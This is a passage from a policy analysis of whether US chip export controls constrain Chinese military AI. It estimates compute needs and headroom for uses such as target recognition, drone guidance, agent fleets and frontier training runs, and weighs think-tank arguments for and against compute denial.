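The laboratory and the analysis centre have enough chips in every column, even if the PLA owns only the chips researchers have found in public tenders. Whether the two larger uses have enough depends on the PLA's share of the national supply.

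The uncertainty about China's total chip supply affects headroom much less than the military's share does. If China had 1.5 million chips instead of 3 million, the figures in the 1% column would halve, and the frontier run's headroom would be 0.5. With 5 million chips, it would be 1.7. Moving from a 1% share to first claim raises headroom a hundredfold.

These figures each cover a single use, but a military has many at once. Five hundred laboratories and ten analysis centres would together need 15,000 H100s, half of the 1% share.

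### First claim or competition

The PLA currently appears to compete for chips like any other customer. Its units publish tenders, some of which fail, and its suppliers include tiny trading companies. The 1% share is an assumption, but ChinaTalk's demand figures offer some support for it. ChinaTalk estimates that surveillance, industrial systems and military-related AI together need 45,000 H100 equivalents of running capacity, though this is the article's least confident estimate. If a third of that demand were military, meeting it would take about 27,000 installed H100 equivalents at 55% use.

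Chip supply would be a bigger obstacle to a larger share than money. At the price Northwestern Polytechnical paid, renting 100,000 H200s would cost about 9.5 billion yuan a year, around 0.5% of China's official 2025 defence budget of 1.78 trillion yuan. But nobody could rent that many at that price. The fleet would need almost a quarter as many chips as ChinaTalk estimates are installed to run models for all of China's users, so the PLA would have to outbid companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba or wait for more production.

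The H100 figures probably understate the computing power available for agents, because generating text depends more on memory speed than on peak arithmetic, and the H20 has faster memory than the H100. If each of China's 1.5 million H20s counted as a full H100 for this work, the agent fleet's headroom would rise from 0.3 to about 0.4 with a 1% share, and from 30 to 43 with first claim.

If the military had first claim on China's chips, the government would order companies to hand them over or run military jobs on them. It could do so in a war, and probably sooner for a project it considered vital. The military would then have plenty of chips, but the civilian economy would lose them. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese training uses about 298 million H100-hours a year. One frontier run takes 70 million, nearly a quarter of that, so a military run of that size would delay the commercial models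 that the PLA also uses.

Even with a headroom of 100, China could not necessarily do a hundred frontier runs at once, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of similar chips with fast links between them. Agents and image detectors can run on scattered chips of different types. Huawei's newest chip has about half the speed of an H100, so a frontier run would take some 58,000 of them at 40% utilisation, or 93,000 if Huawei's software limited utilisation to 25%. CSIS similarly argues that competition between frontier developers depends on how many chips China can concentrate in one laboratory, not on the national total. It judged that China could probably already build clusters of 100,000 chips.

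A training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest known, would need 146,000 H100s for a hundred days. The PLA would have about 20 times that many chips if it had first claim on China's supply, and about a fifth of that many if it had a 1% share. It could make do with fewer chips by training for longer. With a 1% share, the run would take about 16 months and leave no chips for anything else.

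## Does denying compute constrain military AI?

A PLA laboratory that needs ten H100s would have plenty even if the military held only 1% of China's chips, while a single frontier training run would use up the whole 1%. The case for compute denial rests on four premises:

1. The controls reduce the compute that China can obtain.
2. The military use needs more compute than remains, or has to compete with other users for it.
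3. Better data, better algorithms, smaller models or longer runs cannot make up the difference.
4. Less compute therefore means less military capability.

All four have to hold for the same use. Evidence that Chinese frontier developers are short of chips, for example, doesn't show whether a drone maker is.

### What the controls take away

Chinese analysts acknowledged to the state-run Global Times that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power (Tao, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026).

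Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Ending H200 licences and strictly enforcing controls on smuggling and remote access would raise the 2027 ratio from 6:1 to 12:1. If the American total stayed the same, China's would halve. Part of that loss would be chips rented abroad, which the PLA does not use for secret work, so China's domestic supply would fall by less than the total. But companies that lost their foreign capacity would compete harder for domestic chips.

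If the United States allowed H200 sales, China could buy twice as much AI computing power as it can make, according to a report cited in CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026). Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of compute for frontier training, at least in the short term. Few H200s have reached China so far.

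Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that hardware controls are futile, partly because Chinese companies stockpile, smuggle and rent the restricted chips. They also show how published code can reveal a company's hardware. For example, Tencent's training scripts use direct chip-to-chip links that Nvidia enables only on its data-centre models. Chinese companies do get restricted chips in these ways, but the estimate of 3 million H100 equivalents in China already includes stockpiled and smuggled chips, and the United States still has several times as much compute.

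Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that in the longer term tighter controls speed up China's own chip industry, while sales keep China dependent on American technology. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) agree that the restrictions add to Beijing's incentive to build its own chips, though they also say that the restrictions are reducing access now. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, replies that Beijing will subsidise its chipmakers whatever Washington does, because it knows that the United States could cut off supplies at any time. Beijing has already told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Bresnick's account of Beijing's motives is convincing, but a ban also gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from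 Nvidia.

By 2030, Chinese production could matter as much as American policy. Rhodium Group projects a ratio of about 5:1 both if the United States enforces strict controls and China's chip industry expands well, and if the controls are looser and the industry does badly.

### Whether the military runs short

The controls would have to remove nearly all of China's compute before most military users ran short. For a military with a 1% share, headroom falls to one when the national supply is:

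H100s needed ÷ 0.01

China's total compute is estimated at 3 million H100s today. A ten-chip laboratory would run short only if that total fell below 1,000. An analysis centre with 1,000 chips would run short below 100,000, a cut of 97%. A frontier training run would run short below 2.9 million, and a fleet of about a million software agents below 10 million.

Denying compute can also hurt a military user by forcing it to outbid others for chips. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, argues that advanced chips only make AI cheaper, and that China will accept higher costs for military systems. Recent prices support this. Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $31,500 more than usual for each of its H200s. The same premium would add $315,000 to the cost of ten chips and $3.2 billion to the cost of 100,000, which is just over 1% of China's official defence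 budget. The PLA could afford even the larger sum, but it would mostly be taking chips from other Chinese users, since high prices increase the national supply only by attracting more smugglers.

### Substitutes for compute

Gupta, Walker and Reddie also argue that good software makes up for weak chips. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent trained it on Nvidia's slower H20s. With 52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion tokens, the run took an estimated:

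6 × (5.2 × 10^10) × (7 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

About 640 H100s or 4,300 H20s could do that much computation in a hundred days at 40% utilisation. *Whack-a-Chip* puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the H20's peak 16-bit rate is only about 15% of the H100's. Tencent could make up for slow chips by using more of them, because the H20 was legal to buy. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take over 190,000 H20s for the same period, a much harder cluster to build.

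Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because developers now gain a lot from more efficient algorithms and model designs. The usual reply is that a developer with more chips can adopt the same improvements and stay ahead.

Both are right, but about different uses. A follower can wait for more efficient algorithms if its task has a fixed standard, as translation does, but not if its opponents are also improving, as in cyber operations.

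Longer runs can make up for limited compute only in training. A laboratory can train a model for ten months instead of three, but an intelligence centre can't wait months for an analysis of today's satellite images. It can instead use smaller models, or use a detector to select the few image tiles that a large model should analyse.

### From compute to military capability

McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's frontier AI will ultimately hamper the PLA too, because the PLA deploys commercial models. That follows for systems that are built on those models and would improve noticeably with a better one. For target recognition, jamming and maintenance, the PLA would gain more from better images, recordings and repair records than from more chips.

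Gupta and Reddie's *The LLM Mirage* goes further and argues that AI changes a war mainly by making it cheaper to destroy expensive equipment, and that small specialised models do this better than large general ones. The drone figures from Ukraine illustrate this. Suppose an attack drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, so that each hit costs about $3,300. If a $70 guidance module raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $760. The module contains no controlled chip, so compute denial could not have prevented the improvement. The United States is especially exposed to such cheap weapons because it relies on a few very expensive ships and aircraft.

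Bresnick concedes that several applications, particularly in computer vision, "do not necessarily require advanced chips", but maintains that combining sensor data, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions do. The PLA may want decision support more than other armies do, because Chinese strategists distrust its inexperienced officers. The earlier estimates support Bresnick on language models with many users, which can take thousands of chips, but not on sensor data, because combining detections into ship tracks takes far less compute than detecting the ships.

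Gupta and Reddie want the government to test what AI systems can do and set hardware thresholds accordingly. If a test showed that mid-range chips were enough for a dangerous task, officials would extend the controls to those chips. But this would often produce a threshold nobody could enforce. Chips from 2016 were enough to train the destroyer detector, and a hobby computer can run an automatic bombing module. The tests would still be worth doing, because officials would learn which weapons the controls cannot stop.

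### Starving military laboratories

Denial could work by keeping chips out of the PLA's own laboratories. This would affect only a few unusually large projects, such as exact radar simulation, self-play for very ambitious wargames, and image models trained on a whole satellite archive. Laboratories with smaller projects might face failed tenders and high prices, but they need so few chips that some will usually reach them. Janet Egan of CNAS told TaiwanPlus that preventing military use of advanced chips is "virtually impossible". Egan was arguing against H200 sales, but the difficulty applies equally to the chips already in China.

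Huang denies that the PLA wants American chips. McFaul and Bresnick quote him as saying that it "simply can't rely" on them, and that China does not need American technology to build its military. There is good reason to believe this about weapons, since no army wants to depend on parts that its enemy can cut off or tamper with. McFaul and Bresnick respond with procurement records, including a July 2025 request from a PLA unit for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". These records refute Huang's claim for research, but not for weapons. A laboratory can use a foreign chip now and replace it later, but a missile has to work during a war. McFaul and Bresnick also acknowledge that many of the documents require domestic technology, and that they cannot tell how widely the PLA uses American chips.

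Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, said in 2023 that the PLA's active weapons mostly use 45- and 28-nanometre chips, according to South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately*. These manufacturing generations are much older than the H100's. In the same article, Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that US export controls would affect military work that is "computing intensive", such as training or deploying frontier models. Zhou's argument covers the chips inside weapons but leaves out those used to train their software. Even so, training a target seeker takes so little compute that the controls do little to constrain most current weapons.

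Andrei Chang, of the magazine *Kanwa Asian Defence*, expected China to have more trouble in the long term, because weapons need a steady supply of replacement chips and China made its chips with foreign tools. That is a reason to restrict chipmaking tools and weapon components, which is a different policy from withholding data-centre chips.

### Slowing the civilian models that the PLA adopts

McFaul and Bresnick's best argument is that a chip shortage can limit military AI by slowing civilian companies, even when every PLA laboratory has enough chips. The PLA has asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and China's leading commercial laboratories, not its government, appear to build the country's best models. These companies need tens of thousands of chips. A shortage would affect intelligence analysis, planning, cyber operations and software agents, but it would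 have little effect on detectors, jammers or drone controllers, which can use small models that are already free to download.

Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, argues that advanced American chips could threaten US military superiority if they reach China (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*). His argument is most plausible if having the best general-purpose model comes to matter more in war than it does now.

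The delay so far is modest. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, not much more than the lag Epoch AI measured in cyber capabilities. Tao cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. Chips are only part of the cause, since American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on the output of American models.

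A military can offset a nine-month lag by adopting models faster. If the PLA took three months to put a new model into service and the Pentagon took a year, the two would be using equally capable models. Chatham House similarly argues that, for economies, using AI widely can matter as much as building the best model first.

The lag could grow if AI takes over AI research. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many technology hawks think this would make America's compute lead decisive, while Huang's camp expects a more ordinary step in development. Tadepalli used a formula in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute but as many researchers would move at about 35% of the rival's pace. If AI models running on the same chips did all the research, the laboratory would also have a tenth of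 the labour, and its pace would fall to 10%. The formula is speculative, but the prospect of automated research is the best reason to think that denying compute could matter much more in future than it has so far.

### Limiting how many copies can run

A shortage of chips also limits how many copies of a model the PLA can run at once, even if the model is free. This affects large fleets of agents, vision-language models that examine every satellite image, and language models that process a whole population's calls. With a 37-billion-parameter model and a short context, the PLA can run about 11,000 fewer agents for every 1,000 H100s it lacks. It would presumably switch off the least useful agents first, so losing half its chips would reduce the benefit by less than half.

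To limit how many copies of a model can run, the controls have to cover memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed. David Feith notes in a Hudson Institute paper that the H20's enhanced memory bandwidth makes it useful for large-scale deployment. The H20 moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, so it can generate text about 20% faster when producing only a few texts at a time. The January 2026 licensing rule considers memory bandwidth, but its limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second is well above the H20's bandwidth.

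### Slowing experiments

A shortage of research compute can delay a system without preventing it. Bresnick calls the controls a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon more time. Jennifer Kavanagh, in Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024), said the December 2024 controls would not stop technologies on track for 2027, the year by which US intelligence agencies believe the PLA must be ready for an operation against Taiwan. Kavanagh thought the controls were probably aimed mainly at capabilities for 2035.

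The length of the delay depends on how much of a programme consists of compute-heavy research. On Tadepalli's formula, halving the research compute slows progress to 0.5^0.45 ≈ 73% of its former pace. A nine-year programme that consisted entirely of such research would take about 12 years. If the research made up a fifth of the work, and the rest was engineering and testing at an unchanged pace, the programme would take:

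9 × (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 0.73) ≈ 9.7 years

That is a delay of eight months. Most weapons programmes are probably closer to this second case, and many would see no delay at all. Even a small laboratory can train a radar model a hundred times. Civilian frontier developers are more vulnerable, as are military teams that try to invent new large models instead of copying published ones.

### Hard cases

Chip controls cannot take away an open-weight model that the PLA has already downloaded, but they can limit how many copies it runs at once. They can also hold back the model's successors, which matters more for cyber attacks than for translation.

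Distilling a stronger foreign model is another way around the controls. Suppose a Chinese laboratory buys 100 billion tokens of answers from an American model for $1 million, at $10 per million tokens. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters once on those answers would take an estimated 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about seven H100s running for a hundred days. The American company's chips would generate the answers. The laboratory would still need a good pretrained model to start from, and the result would probably remain weaker than the original. Limiting who can use the American model would do more to stop this than limiting chips. Chatham House recommends such controls, including checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud and what they ask.

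A war would suddenly raise the PLA's demand for compute. Before a war, the PLA might run the heavy imagery workload (640 H100s), process as many calls as Taiwan's population makes (1,700), give its staff a frontier-sized chatbot (3,100) and run 10,000 agents on a smaller model (880). Together these need about 6,300 H100s, so a 1% share of China's chips gives a headroom of almost five. If demand rose tenfold, headroom would fall to about 0.5, but the government could meet the demand by assigning the PLA just 2.1% of China's chips. Denying compute would limit the PLA until those chips were transferred, and the delay could be significant if they had to move to secure sites in the first weeks of a war.

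If the state gave the military permanent first claim on chips, none of the military uses in these estimates would exceed the national supply, and civilian developers would bear the shortage instead. If the PLA took half of those developers' research compute for a year, they would make about nine months' progress instead of twelve, by the same formula as before. The PLA would have more chips but eventually worse models to run on them. A government might accept that in a short war, but in a long peacetime competition the slower progress would outweigh the extra chips.

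### The uses compared

The table gives the estimates for each use. Headroom is 30,000 H100s, or 1% of China's estimated supply, divided by the number of chips needed to train the model in a hundred days or to run it continuously, whichever is larger. The table treats small projects as a ten-chip laboratory. The headroom figures exclude on-board chips because they come from a separate supply. Confidence refers to whether headroom is above or below one, not to the exact figure.

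| Use | Training compute | Deployment compute | Main limit | Headroom | Route by which denial could bind | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | 18–160 H100-hours for a radar model | one small chip on board | images of enemy equipment | 3,000 | none, except for archive-scale models | high |
| Satellite imagery, with detectors | as above | 1–640 H100s | satellites, data links, analysts | 47–3,000 | none | high |
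| Satellite imagery, with a vision-language model on every tile | none if open-weight | 100–9,300 H100s | chips, then analysts | 3–300 | fewer copies | medium |
| Jamming and signal recognition | up to 2,900 H100-hours | one chip on board | recordings of enemy signals | 3,000 | none | medium |
| Exact radar simulation | none | 480 H100s for a year | 64-bit computing, aircraft details | 63 | starved laboratories | low |
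| Drone guidance and swarms | from minutes on one H100 to 170 H100s for a hundred days | one small chip per drone | cameras, testing, production | 180–3,000 | none | high |
| Logistics and maintenance | up to 3 H100-hours | ordinary servers | accurate records | 3,000 | none | high |
| Wargame agents | 34 to 1.5 million H100-hours | a few chips | realism of the simulator | 48–3,000 | starved laboratories, slower experiments | medium |
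| Processing intercepted calls | up to 31,000 H100-hours | 350–1,700 H100s | access to calls, dialect recordings | 18–86 | fewer copies, in a surge | medium |
| Staff chatbots | none if open-weight | 260–3,100 H100s | secure networks | 10–115 | slower civilian models, fewer copies | medium |
| 100,000 to a million agents | none if open-weight | 8,800–670,000 H100s | chips, then people to check the output | 0.04–3.4 | fewer copies | medium |
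| Cyber attack and codebreaking with a frontier model | 70 million H100-hours | up to 1,100 H100s for 60 hours | access to the strongest model | 1 to train, 27 to run | slower civilian models, slower experiments | low |
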